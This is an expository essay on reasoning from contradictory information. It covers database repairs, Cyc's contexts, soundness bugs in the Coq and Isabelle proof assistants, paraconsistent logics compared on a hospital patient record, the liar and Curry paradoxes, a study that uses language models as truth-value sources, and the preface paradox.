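Each name with two salaries doubles the number of repairs, so n such names give 2ⁿ repairs. A payroll with 300 such names would have more repairs than there are atoms in the observable universe. *LinCQA* (Fan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 96 repairs for three tables totaling 18 rows.

We often don't need to construct the repaired databases to answer a query. To find every salary that appears in all of them, we can ask the original, inconsistent database for each name x and salary y such that x has no salary other than y. This query returns the rows for Jones and Stone, which are exactly the consistent answers.

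We can rewrite more complicated questions too. In Fan and colleagues' example, an ordinary query for employees whose office's manager started in 2020 returns three people, but only one is a consistent answer. The database lists her in both New York and Chicago, and the managers of both offices started in 2020, so we can trust the answer without knowing where she works.

Some questions have no known shortcut. Suppose one table lists employees' cities, another lists suppliers' cities, and many people in each have several conflicting entries. We want to know whether some employee and some supplier must be in the same city. To show that the answer is no, we have to find a repair in which no employee shares a city with a supplier. This requires reserving each city for either employees or suppliers so that everyone has at least one listed city reserved for their group. We can check a proposed division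 quickly, but finding one that works may mean searching through an enormous number of combinations.

Jef Wijsen and Paraschos Koutris classified a large family of questions in this way (Hannula 2026, *Getting to the Root*). In this family, each table has a key, such as the name in our example, and no question uses the same table twice. For some of these questions, an ordinary query can find the consistent answers. Others need a different algorithm but are still easy. The rest are coNP-complete, which means a fast general method for any of them would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

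A rewritten query can also be slow if the question links many tables. Suppose one table gives each employee's office, a second gives each office's manager, and a third gives each manager's telephone number. We want to know whether there is sure to be an employee whose entries lead to a number. Hannula shows that a naive evaluation of the rewritten query takes a number of steps that can grow as nᵏ, where n is the size of the database and k is the number of tables in the chain. Starting from the last table is much quicker. We remove every office that has a listed manager with no number, then every employee who has a listed office that is now missing. The answer is yes if any employee is left, and we examine each entry only once.

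Fan and colleagues found a class of questions whose consistent answers can be computed in time proportional to the size of the database. They tested their program on about 400 gigabytes of real data. Even so, they report that most organisations clean their data first, often by making arbitrary choices about what to keep.

### Minsky's objection to consistency

*Repair-Based Semantics for Querying Inconsistent Data* (Bienvenu, 2024) describes how researchers have extended repairs to knowledge bases, which combine stored facts with general rules about the subject. Repairs still hold the data to a standard of consistency. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought this was the wrong standard for an intelligent system.

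Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974) proposed storing knowledge in "frames", which are data structures for typical situations such as a child's birthday party. Frames contain default assumptions that new information can replace. In the last part, Minsky criticised attempts to build common sense from true statements and general rules of inference. One of his examples is the plausible rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A is near C. A program that applies this rule without limit will conclude that everything is near everything else, whereas a person uses it two or three times and stops.

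In a logical system of this kind, adding an axiom can produce new theorems but never remove old ones, so the programmer cannot add an axiom that makes the system stop after three steps. Minsky thought that a developing intelligence must learn which deductions not to take seriously, just as most people eventually laugh at the liar paradox. He did not believe that consistency "is necessary or even desirable in a developing intelligent system". He thought the important thing was how the system handles conflict and learns from its mistakes. He also took Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that enforcing consistency produces limitations, and feared that consistent systems would be too weak.

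The argument from Gödel is the least convincing, since an inconsistent classical theory avoids incompleteness only by proving every statement. Minsky also described consistency as never proving a false statement, but that is soundness, which is much harder to achieve.

The nearness example is stronger. Its rule is useful as long as we apply it only a few times in a row, as with the step from n to n + 1 in Parikh's theory of feasible numbers.

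Patrick Hayes, who defended the use of logic in artificial intelligence, replied in the late 1970s that critics had confused logic with a particular way of running a program. Logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises, but a program that uses it need not derive them all, and a designer can tell the program which deductions to try. Hayes also argued that most of what frames express could be translated into ordinary logic. Around 1980, John McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others developed logics in which a new premise can remove an old conclusion. In such a logic, we can conclude that Tweety can fly if we know that Tweety is a bird, but we withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. New data can remove a consistent query answer in the same way. If we add a second salary for Jones, we can no longer conclude that he earns 3,000.

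These replies deal well with Minsky's complaints about control and about axioms that can only add theorems, but they don't show that anyone could write down a large body of everyday knowledge without contradicting themselves.

### Cyc's contexts

In 1984, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer as statements in a formal language. They eventually stopped requiring the whole collection to be consistent and divided it into contexts called microtheories. Each microtheory is supposed to be consistent on its own, but two of them can disagree. For example, a microtheory about the real world can include the statement that there are no vampires, while one about the novel *Dracula* includes the statement that Dracula is a vampire.

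A microtheory can inherit statements from more general ones, so nobody has to re-enter the facts about gravity for every subject. When a user asks a question in a context, the program reasons only from that context's own statements and those it inherits. This is close to Brown and Priest's chunk and permeate and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide where the boundaries go. The *Dracula* context should inherit the fact that people die when they lose enough blood, but not the statement that there are no vampires, which would make the context inconsistent.

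Contexts let Cyc's developers keep adding to a very large store of knowledge that no one could have made consistent as a whole. Cyc did not achieve the general common sense its founders had hoped for, but that is not much evidence against contexts, since the project might have fallen short for many other reasons, including how much people know.

### Conflicts that developers leave in place

Developers of ordinary software also tolerate disagreement, usually for a limited time. In *Making Inconsistency Respectable in Software Development*, Nuseibeh, Easterbrook and Russo observe that inconsistencies inevitably arise in requirements and designs, and quite often in the finished product. Suppose a hospital's security staff want every screen to lock after one minute, while its surgeons want operating theatre screens to stay on. Developers could make the specification consistent by removing one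 requirement, but that would settle the dispute before anyone had thought about it.

In a passage that Hewitt quotes, the same three researchers describe what developers can do instead. Developers can ignore a conflict if fixing it would take more effort than the likely damage justifies, and revisit it as the project changes. They can defer it and flag the parts of the specification it affects. They can change the rule or add an exception, such as exempting operating theatres from the lock. Or they can improve the specification without resolving everything, perhaps by adding a warning for the surgeons.

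Robert Balzer suggested in 1991 that software could attach a marker to any data that breaks a rule. Parts of the program that can handle the problem can still use the data, while the marker keeps it away from the parts that can't. This protection works only for conflicts that somebody has detected. Nobody had marked the thruster figures for the Mars Climate Orbiter, although the navigators had noticed during the flight that some of their numbers did not agree.

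### Programs as proofs

Most programming languages contain a stranger kind of contradiction, which their designers knowingly put there. A type is a kind of data, such as whole numbers or lists of names. Logicians noticed that they could read types as propositions and programs as proofs. A program that turns data of type A into data of type B is then a proof of "if A then B", because it turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A pair with one item of each type is a proof of "A and B". A type with no values stands for a false proposition, since nothing could prove it.

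Nearly every programming language lets a definition refer to itself without restriction. A programmer can therefore declare x to have any type and define x as x. The type checker accepts this definition because both sides have the same type. So every type has a program, including the type with no values. If types are read as propositions and programs as proofs, the language proves every proposition.

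This does no harm to the programmer. A type checker in a well-designed language guarantees only that if a program returns a value, the value will be of the right type. The computer will never finish calculating x, so the guarantee still holds.

The danger is more serious when programmers reason about what their programs do. We can prove that reversing any finite list twice gives back the original list. But in some languages, such as Haskell, a program can also work with the endless list 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculating each item only when it needs it. Reversal has to start from the last item, and this list has none. A program that prints the first item of the original list prints 1, but a program that reverses the list twice before printing the first item runs forever.

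Nils Anders Danielsson, John Hughes, Jeremy Gibbons and Patrik Jansson showed when such reasoning is safe in *Fast and Loose Reasoning is Morally Correct* (2006). They interpreted the same programs in two ways. In the first interpretation, every calculation produces a proper value. In the second, which is closer to how Haskell behaves, values can be undefined or only partly defined. They then defined when two values in the second interpretation are related. Ordinary data values are related if they are equal and fully defined, and functions are related if they give related results for related inputs. They proved that if two complete programs have the same meaning in the first interpretation, their meanings in the second are related.

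A programmer can prove that two programs are equivalent while ignoring undefined values, and the programs will agree whenever their inputs are fully defined. The theorem covers only programs without unrestricted recursion, so it doesn't justify reasoning from x. Like Parikh's theorem about short proofs, it shows when people can rely on a system that is inconsistent as a whole, though its limit depends on the data rather than the size of the proof. A programmer who replaces "reverse twice" with "do nothing" has to know that the lists are finite, or accept that the new program sometimes finishes when the old one would not.

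### False theorems in proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025), a proof is itself a program, and the assistant accepts it after checking its type. The assistant usually doesn't need to run the proof, so if any recursion were allowed, defining x as x would count as a proof of anything. Lean and Rocq therefore accept a recursive definition only if they can establish that the recursion ends. If this check accepts a recursion that never ends, somebody may be able to prove a falsehood.

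In 2013, Coq users discovered that its check on recursive programs led to a contradiction when combined with a popular extra axiom, which says that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. The developers made the check stricter in version 8.5 and warned that it might now reject some recursive programs with complicated types. Users had to rewrite the rejected programs, but the rejection did not make their theorems false.

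Isabelle, another proof assistant, had a flaw in the way it handled definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an example in 2015 that takes three steps:

1. Declare c to be a truth value, without saying yet whether it is true or false.
2. Define a type T whose members are "true" and c.
3. Define c as the statement that T has at least two different members.

Suppose a type T contains "true" and the value of c, and c is defined as the statement that T has more than one member. If c is true, then T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, then T has two members, "true" and "false", so c is true. Isabelle's check for circular definitions did not detect this circle because part of it ran through a type. Kunčar and Popescu described a stricter check and proved that definitions which pass it cannot introduce a contradiction.

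Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, in *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (2025), report that people have found about one critical bug a year in the proof assistant Coq. To reduce the risk, they wrote a new checker for most of Coq's core and used Coq to prove that the checker follows the official rules exactly. They had to assume that the rules are consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this within Coq. Their work protects users against mistakes in the checker's code but not against a contradiction in the rules.

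When developers fix a bug of this kind, they can run the corrected program on the existing library of proofs and see which ones fail. No well-known theorem seems to have been lost this way. One likely reason is that the known contradictions need odd constructions, such as defining a type by how many members it has, which a mathematician checking a proof about prime numbers has no reason to use. A program that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to come across a contradiction.

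Chow suggested in the mailing list discussion that systems that had been "formally verified" but were still wrong might come closest to a real case of Turing's hidden contradiction. He expected such cases to look more like silly bugs than like a subtle flaw in the axioms. The Coq and Isabelle cases fall between the two. They were software bugs, but they let users derive a contradiction through steps that the software accepted as correct.

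### Does software need a different logic?

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all keep explosion and try to prevent contradictions. Hewitt thought this approach could not work for large information systems, and proposed Direct Logic as a standard to replace classical logic in computer science. Direct Logic drops the general form of proof by contradiction, the rule that a supposition is false if it leads to a contradiction. In an inconsistent theory, this rule can make us reject a statement that did not cause the contradiction. For example, if we suppose that the patient's blood type is O, we can derive a contradiction from the two entries about the allergy, and then use the rule to conclude that the blood type is not O.

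Direct Logic keeps disjunctive syllogism, so it has to block the usual proof of explosion at the step from "A" to "A or B". It also gives up the law of absorption, which would bring that step back by making "A" equivalent to "A and (A or B)".

Hewitt illustrates the need for Direct Logic with rules based on Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Sane airmen must fly, those who fly are crazy, and crazy airmen need not fly. If we add that the airman Yossarian is sane, we can prove both that he flies and that he doesn't. Hewitt adds that the Moon has no obligation to fly, and observes that we can then prove in classical logic that the Moon flies, which he presents as an absurd result of inconsistent information.

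But the conclusion about the Moon does not depend on the contradiction about Yossarian. It follows from these three premises, with Hewitt's rules applied to everything and not only to airmen:

1. Anything sane is obliged to fly.
2. Anything that is not obliged to fly, and does not fly, is sane.
3. The Moon is not obliged to fly.

From 1 and 3, the Moon is not sane. So, by 2, it is either obliged to fly or does fly. It is not obliged to, so it flies. These premises are consistent, but the argument goes wrong because the second is false of the Moon. The argument uses contraposition, De Morgan's laws, double negation and disjunctive syllogism, all of which Hewitt lists among the rules that Direct Logic keeps. He says that Direct Logic does not prove that the Moon flies, but it seems that it does, unless it further restricts one of these rules.

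Hewitt warned on the mailing list against using resolution, a standard method for automatic proof, to reason about large software systems. To prove a statement, the program adds the statement's negation to the stored information and looks for a contradiction. If the stored information already contains a contradiction, the program can "prove" any statement.

Programmers can reduce this danger without changing the logic. In 1965 Larry Wos and colleagues introduced the set of support strategy, which requires each step the program takes to use the negated question or something derived from it. If we ask whether the patient's blood type is not O, the program adds "the blood type is O" and finds no entry that conflicts with it, so it stops without reaching the contradiction about the allergy. If we ask whether to test the blood sugar, it adds "do not test" and combines this with the rule about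 diabetics to get "the patient is not diabetic". This conflicts with the entry that lists her as diabetic, so the program answers yes. It also concludes that we should use the other drug, which is what the nurse would do.

This does not make the record safe for every use. If we ask whether "the patient is not allergic or the blood type is not O", the program will return yes, because one entry records that she is not allergic. It will also return yes if we ask whether she is allergic. From these two answers, we can infer by disjunctive syllogism that the blood type is not O. The restriction protects us only while nobody reasons from the program's combined answers.

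Others on the list doubted that logic was at fault. Ericsson-Zenith (2013) thought that the problem with software lay in engineering, human capacity and training. Hamilton (2013) agreed that a machine would need some robust way to reason from conflicting records, but called it "some sort of category mistake" to make this the duty of logic. He seems to have been only partly right, because consistent query answering uses logic to define which answers we can trust. However, it applies ordinary classical logic to each repair and does not need a new logic.

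None of the working systems described here depends on Direct Logic, and it has not become the standard Hewitt wanted. He was right that people will keep using large systems whose parts disagree. To show that these systems need a different logic, he would have had to answer Chow's first question by citing a real failure in which a program drew its conclusion from a contradiction.

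## Which logics can reason from contradictory premises, and what do they give up?

Hewitt's Direct Logic is one of many paraconsistent logics developed since the 1940s, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. The better-known ones have exact definitions, so we can work out what each allows us to conclude from the patient record. Its entries are A (the patient is allergic to the standard drug), "not A", O (the patient has blood type O), D (the patient is diabetic), and the rules "not A or B" and "not D or S", where B means "use the other drug" and S means "test the blood sugar". We want to be able to conclude O and S but not "not O", and to get a defensible answer about B.

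### Statements that can be both true and false

Graham Priest's LP, or "logic of paradox" (1979), allows a statement to be true (t), false (f), or both (b). The tables below include a fourth value, neither (n), which Nuel Belnap's logic uses but LP does not. "Not" swaps t and f and leaves b and n unchanged.

| X and Y | Y is t | Y is b | Y is f | Y is n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X is t** | t | b | f | n |
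| **X is b** | b | b | f | f |
| **X is f** | f | f | f | f |
| **X is n** | n | f | f | n |

| X or Y | Y is t | Y is b | Y is f | Y is n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X is t** | t | t | t | t |
| **X is b** | t | b | b | t |
| **X is f** | t | b | f | n |
| **X is n** | t | t | n | n |

A statement with the value b is at least true, so it can serve as a premise. An argument is valid in LP if no assignment of values makes every premise t or b and the conclusion f.

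A and "not A" are both at least true only if A is b (both true and false). O can still be t (only true), which makes "not O" f (only false), so "not O" does not follow from the record. O does follow, since it is one of the premises. The four-line derivation of explosion fails at its last step, which infers "not O" from "A or not O" and "not A". Both of those are b, but "not O" is f.

S does not follow. If D is b and S is f, then "not D" is b, which makes the rule "not D or S" b as well, so every premise is at least true but S is not. This seems unreasonable, because no entry contradicts D. But in LP the premise D requires only that D be at least true, and we cannot add that it is not also false. Writing "not not D" doesn't help, since that always has the same value as D. B fails to follow for the same reason, though that failure is easier to justify because A is in dispute.

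LP keeps every logical truth of classical logic, even "not both A and not A", which is both true and false when A is. It gives up disjunctive syllogism, the step from "X or Y" and "not X" to "Y". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also loses modus ponens, the step from "D" and "if D then S" to "S", if we read "if D then S" as "not D or S".

### What a computer has been told

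In *How a Computer Should Think* (1977), Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. The values describe what the sources have told the computer. A statement is t if some source has asserted it and none has denied it, f if some source has denied it and none has asserted it, b if it has been both asserted and denied, and n if it has been neither. For example, if the family doctor reports that a patient has an allergy and a clinic reports that there is none, the statement that the patient has the allergy is b. Giving it that value doesn't require anyone to believe that the patient both is and is not allergic.

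This is a natural way to describe a hospital's files, but it gives us fewer conclusions than LP. O follows but "not O" does not, and S is lost as before. We also lose some logical truths. If no source has mentioned smoking, the computer cannot conclude that the patient either smokes or does not smoke, because both halves of that statement have the value n.

We can see why S does not follow by replacing each "not X" in the record with a new letter X*, meaning that somebody has denied X. The record becomes A, A*, "A* or B", O, D, and "D* or S". These six statements are consistent in classical logic because nothing connects A with A*. An ordinary proof program could derive O from them, but not O*, B or S. It cannot derive S because D does not rule out D*.

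If we first rewrite the premises and the conclusion so that "not" applies only to single letters, this translation gives exactly the consequences of Belnap's logic. Adding the premise "X or X*" for every letter X gives the consequences of LP. To recover S, we need one more premise, "not both D and D*". Several other paraconsistent logics provide ways to obtain that premise.

### Assuming as little contradiction as possible

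Priest later proposed a stronger logic, minimally inconsistent LP, which supplies the missing premise by default. It ignores any assignment that makes more statements b than the premises require. In our record, only A has to be b, so we consider only assignments where D is t. Then "not D" is f, so the rule "not D or S" can be true only if S is true. B still does not follow, because "not A" is b and already satisfies the rule about the other drug.

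This gives the answers we wanted for O and S, but new premises can cancel old conclusions. If a clinic reports that the patient is not diabetic, D must also be b, and S no longer follows.

Sometimes the premises contain a contradiction but do not determine where it is. Suppose a nurse adds "not S" because somebody tested the patient's blood sugar an hour ago. This conflicts with D and the rule about diabetics. We can satisfy all three entries by making either D or S both true and false, and the method allows either choice. If D is the one that is both, S can be simply false, so S does not follow.

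Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed adaptive logics, which apply the same idea to the course of an argument. An adaptive logic has a set of basic rules that are always safe, a list of abnormalities (usually contradictions), and a strategy for handling them. We can use disjunctive syllogism only conditionally, because it is not one of the basic rules. We may infer S on the condition that D is not contradictory, and we withdraw S if we find that D may be contradictory.

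We may have to withdraw a conclusion even if no new information arrives, because we can notice more of what the premises imply. We can adapt an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy to the hospital. Suppose the record includes the nurse's "not S" and also "S or T", where T is an instruction to telephone the patient. We first infer T, provided that S is not contradictory. Then we notice that D and the rule about diabetics imply S, which contradicts "not S". Since S may be contradictory, we withdraw T.

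Careful people accept a statement until they find a contradiction involving it, and adaptive logics work in a similar way. But when the premises include rules about all patients or all numbers, no general procedure can always confirm that further reasoning won't overturn a conclusion.

### Marking a statement as consistent

In the 1960s the Brazilian logician Newton da Costa developed logics in which users can state that a sentence behaves consistently. Logicians now call this family the logics of formal inconsistency, and write ○A for "A behaves consistently". In these logics, we cannot infer an arbitrary sentence B from A and "not A" unless we also have ○A.

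This lets us recover the blood sugar test if we add ○D to the record:

1. Either "not D" or S. (Entry.)
2. If "not D" holds, it clashes with D. Since D behaves consistently, everything follows, including S.
3. If S holds, S follows immediately.
4. So S follows in either case.

B follows only if we also assert ○A, but that would let us derive everything, because the record already contains both A and "not A". The same happens if we have asserted ○D and a clinic reports that the patient is not diabetic. The operator marks exactly where an argument depends on consistency, but the user has to decide where to put it, and the six entries don't contain that information.

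In da Costa's system C₁, ○A abbreviates "not (A and not A)". This definition would be useless in LP, where that formula is always at least true. It is informative in C₁ because da Costa's "not" obeys fewer laws. One strange result is that "not (A and not A)" and "not (not A and A)" are not equivalent, although they differ only in the order of their parts.

### Keeping the premises apart

Another group of methods keeps classical logic but restricts which premises can be used together. The earliest is discussive logic, which the Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948. He imagined a discussion in which each participant is consistent but disagrees with the others. A statement is part of the discussion if at least one participant holds it. "A" and "not A" can both be part of the discussion, but "A and not A" cannot, because no participant holds it.

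We can no longer infer a conjunction from its two parts, so we lose many arguments that need two premises. If D comes from the family doctor and "not D or S" comes from the hospital's manual, perhaps neither source supports S. Jaśkowski solved this by introducing a conditional that means roughly "if anyone in the discussion states D, then S".

In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from maximal consistent subsets of the premises. Such a subset contains no contradiction, but adding any other premise would create one. The patient record has two such subsets. One drops "not A" and keeps the other five entries, while the other drops A. If we accept only what follows from every maximal consistent subset, we get O and S but not B, which follows only from the subset that contains A. Database repairs gave the same answers.

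We could instead accept whatever follows from at least one of the subsets, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the method. That would also give us B, along with both A and "not A". "Not O" still would not follow, because no single subset implies it. But we could not combine our conclusions, since we would accept both "A or not O" and "not A", which together imply "not O".

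Rescher and Manor's method is easy to explain to a classical logician, but its answers depend on how the information is written down. Suppose a clinic's form states "not allergic, and blood type O" as a single entry. The subset that keeps A then has to drop the whole entry, so O no longer follows from every subset. In LP, O still follows from the combined entry.

Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings began a related approach, preservationism, in the late 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paraphrasing Gillman Payette, describes it as reasoning "from consistent subsets of premises." Preservationists measure how inconsistent a set of premises is by its level, the smallest number of consistent groups we can divide it into. A consistent set has level 1. The patient record has level 2, because A and "not A" have to go into different groups. The record forces a conclusion if, however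 we divide it into two consistent groups, at least one group implies that conclusion.

O is forced because it has to be in one of the groups, but S is not, because we could put D with A and "not D or S" with "not A", and then neither group implies S. We can still draw a weaker conclusion. If we divide any three entries between two groups, at least two of them must be together, so we can conclude that at least two of O, D and "not D or S" hold together, but not which two.

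Forcing is very cautious, and plainly too cautious for our record. It does guarantee that reasoning won't make matters worse, because we can still divide the record and everything it forces into two consistent groups. But it gives no protection against a single entry of the form "A and not A", which no division can make consistent. With such an entry, forcing reverts to classical logic, and every statement follows.

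### Requiring premises to be relevant

Relevant logicians think explosion would be a bad inference even if nobody ever contradicted themselves. The blood type has nothing to do with the allergy, so no information about the allergy should settle the blood type. In the logics that Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed, "if X then Y" can be a logical truth only if X and Y share a basic statement, which rules out "if A and not A, then O".

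Anderson and Belnap's objection to the four-line proof of explosion concerns the word "or". They argued that when we say the lost keys are in the coat or the car, we mean "if they are not in the coat, they are in the car". We can apply disjunctive syllogism to such a statement, but we cannot derive it merely from the fact that the keys are in the coat, so the second line of the proof would fail. If "or" means only that at least one half is true, the second line is fine, but Anderson and Belnap reject the last one. They think the proof looks convincing because it switches from one meaning to the other.

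Relevant logics have a conditional that obeys modus ponens even when the premises are inconsistent. If the hospital writes its rules with this conditional instead of as disjunctions, both "test the blood sugar" and "use the other drug" follow. The nurse would also do both, but her reason was safety. If the manual also contained "if the patient is not allergic, use the standard drug", then "use the standard drug" would follow too, and relevant logic would give her no reason to prefer either drug.

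Relevant logics also have a more demanding conditional than classical logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relevant logicians reject the inference from "B" to "if A then B". For example, they would not infer "if it is raining, the patient is diabetic" from "the patient is diabetic".

The table compares what these methods give us.

| Method | O | S | B | "Not O" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
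| Classical logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every statement follows |
| LP and Belnap's logic | Yes | No | No | No | No disjunctive syllogism |
| Minimally inconsistent LP | Yes | Yes | No | No | New premises cancel conclusions |
| Da Costa's logics, with ○D | Yes | Yes | No | No | Somebody has to vouch for D |
| Every maximal consistent subset | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on how we write the entries |
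| Preservationist forcing | Yes | No | No | No | Few conclusions from several premises |
| Relevant logic, with its own conditional | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | We have to rewrite the rules |

### Are any contradictions true?

We can use any of these logics without believing that contradictions are ever true, just as a hospital can keep conflicting records about a patient without believing that all of them are correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares people who use the logics this way to doctors or mechanics, because they see contradictions as faults and want to limit the damage. Dialetheism is the much stronger view that some contradictions are true. Dialetheists, including Priest, reject trivialism, the view that everything is true, so they normally need a paraconsistent logic.

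The best argument for dialetheism comes from the liar paradox, as in "This sentence is not true." Deriving the contradiction seems to require only the principle that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes. Dialetheists keep this principle and accept that the sentence is both true and not true. Classical logicians would restrict the principle. Alfred Tarski, for example, held that a consistent language cannot contain its own truth predicate. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Priest co-wrote says the usual solutions are largely matters of expedience. That is a reasonable complaint about some of them, but accepting the contradiction also has drawbacks.

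One loss comes from a paradox that the logician Haskell Curry published in 1942. Let C be the sentence "If this sentence is true, the patient is three hundred years old."

1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then, given what C means, if C is true, the patient is three hundred years old.
3. From lines 1 and 2, the patient is three hundred years old.
4. We derived line 3 from the supposition that C is true. So if C is true, the patient is three hundred years old.
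5. Line 4 is what C means, so C is true.
6. From lines 4 and 5, the patient is three hundred years old.

The same argument works with any statement in place of the one about the patient's age, so it makes a theory trivial. It does not use negation or derive a contradiction, so weakening the rules for negation does not block it.

LP blocks the argument at line 3 because it lacks modus ponens. A dialetheist who wants a conditional that obeys modus ponens must block it another way. Many forbid contraction, the use of the same supposition twice to reach a conclusion. Line 3 uses the supposition in line 1 both directly and through line 2. Anderson and Belnap's best-known relevant logic, R, allows contraction, so it can't be combined with an unrestricted principle about truth. Ross Brady used weaker relevant logics to show that a set theory with unrestricted axioms can contain contradictions without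 being trivial. A hospital's records avoid this problem because they contain no sentences about their own truth.

Da Costa's operator ○ causes similar trouble for dialetheists. Consider "This sentence is false and behaves consistently." Suppose it does behave consistently. If it is true, it is also false, and if it is false, its description of itself is correct, so it is also true. Either way, a sentence that behaves consistently is both true and false, so everything follows. The only other possibility is that the sentence is both true and false without behaving consistently. But if it is true, it does behave consistently, and again everything follows. So a dialetheist who accepts the unrestricted principle about truth cannot also accept an operator like ○ that applies to every sentence, even though we needed this operator to recover S.

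### Why not just remove the error?

A classical logician could object that we don't need these logics. A and "not A" cannot both be true of the patient, so somebody should repeat the allergy test and delete the false entry. We can then derive S classically, and also B if the allergy is real. A hospital that reasons around the contradiction instead might leave a dangerous mistake in its files for years.

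This is good advice once somebody has found the contradiction and has time to investigate it. Until then, paraconsistent logic protects us from wrong answers that depend on explosion, even if nobody has noticed the contradiction. That is the best argument for using it as a tool, and we can still correct the record later.

The advice to remove the error also works better against some methods than others. Rescher and Manor apply classical logic to each consistent subset, so a classical logician can accept their method as a policy for choosing premises. When an adaptive logician withdraws a conclusion, it looks much like an ordinary person changing their mind. But classical logicians and defenders of LP disagree about which arguments are valid. Against a dialetheist, the advice assumes what is in dispute, since the dialetheist thinks the liar sentence contains no error.

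### The difficulty of computing the answers

A logic can block explosion without making computation harder. Replacing "not A" with A* turns a problem in Belnap's logic into a classical problem of about the same size, which an ordinary theorem prover can solve.

Methods that recover S are usually harder to run. To show that a statement does not follow from every maximal consistent subset, we have to find one that does not imply it. We also have to confirm that this subset is maximal by showing that each omitted premise would contradict it. So we have to search through candidate subsets, and checking each one may itself be hard. Minimally inconsistent LP has the same difficulty, because we have to check that no other assignment satisfies the premises with fewer contradictions. Computer scientists believe that both tasks are harder in the worst case than deciding what follows in classical logic.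 The number of maximal consistent subsets can also double with each separate contradiction, as the number of database repairs did.

For our patient the calculation is trivial. The difficulty matters for large stores of information, which are also where hidden contradictions are most likely.

### Asking a language model for the values

As with database repairs, a false entry that nothing contradicts still gives a false answer, whichever of these logics we use. A paraconsistent logic therefore needs good information as much as classical logic does, and recent research has tried to get it from language models.

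Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neuro-symbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, designed a reasoning program that follows Belnap's proposal and uses a language model as its source of information. The program queries the model separately on whether it can verify a basic statement and whether it can refute it. Each answer can be yes, no, or undefined, which allows nine combinations. The program repeats each query several times, takes the majority answer, and stores it so that the value cannot change during a proof.

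The program uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is more restrictive than Belnap's. If the answer about B is undefined, so is the answer about "A or B", even if the model has verified A. The program therefore cannot rely on the step from A to "A or B", and disjunctive syllogism fails too.

Allen and colleagues prove that the program's rules remain sound and complete when a language model supplies the values. Sound rules never lead from true premises to an untrue conclusion, and complete rules can derive everything that follows from the premises. The proof is short because the rules already worked for every possible assignment of values, and the model supplies one of them. The theorem doesn't show that the model's answers are correct, only that the reasoning from them is.

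To test the answers, the researchers used 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two sets of factual questions, GPQA and SimpleQA. They tried six language models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the two-question method with simply asking whether the answer was true. They scored accuracy from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to true and false answers. These are the averages for the three larger models:

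| | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Score with two questions | 0.699 | 0.736 |
| Score with one question | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| Share with a definite verdict from two questions | 59% | 58% |
| Share both verified and refuted | 30% | 31% |
| Share neither verified nor refuted | 11% | 11% |

The two-question method's higher scores are less impressive than they look, because Allen and colleagues scored it only where it gave a definite verdict, while the one-question method had to answer everything. Any method that skips the harder questions is likely to score better on the rest. The two-question method also used roughly twice as many tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. More strikingly, the models both verified and refuted the same answer in about three cases out of ten, so a program that uses them this way will need some method for handling contradictions.

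An expanded version of the paper describes a working program and a test of it on statements about medicines. The researchers wrote 28 general rules, some of them deliberately false, and 200 facts about particular drugs. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes Valium, are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and checked each one with GPT-4o. It found 92 conflicts between the rules' conclusions and the model's answers, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a rule had classed as non-addictive. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute two other conclusions. One was that aspirin is safe for the heart, which depends on the patient.

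The run took almost 13 minutes. Applying the rules took 0.006 seconds, and waiting for the language model took nearly all the rest.

Allen and colleagues' program derived its 712 statements by applying rules such as "every benzodiazepine is a sedative" to particular drugs, which does not involve explosion. A classical program could have applied the same rules, sent the model the same questions, and printed the same list of disagreements. The researchers argue that a classical program would have faced explosion here, which is true of one that searches for classical proofs of arbitrary statements. They leave a direct comparison with classical reasoning for future work.

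The list is still useful, especially for following the classical logician's advice to remove the errors. A pharmacist who saw 25 conflicts about opioids would quickly find the false rule behind them. But until somebody deletes such a rule, its conclusions stay in the program alongside the model output that contradicts them. If another rule allowed pharmacists to dispense non-addictive drugs without a review, the program would apply it to Valium.

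## Can it be rational to hold beliefs that cannot all be true?

Advice to remove an error is good when somebody can find the error, but people often have good reason to think that some of their beliefs are false without knowing which. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) gives the standard example. An author believes every claim in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, which she had checked just as carefully, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Both attitudes seem sensible, and we would think her conceited if she claimed that the book had no errors. But if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false, so her beliefs cannot all be true. She can see this herself, unlike someone with a hidden contradiction.

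Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, each 99.9 per cent likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. So the author should be very confident of each claim, but should also think there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one is false. The author should still be much less confident of the preface than of each claim, but the difference would shrink in a longer book. With 6,905 such claims, it is 99.9 per cent likely that at least one is false.

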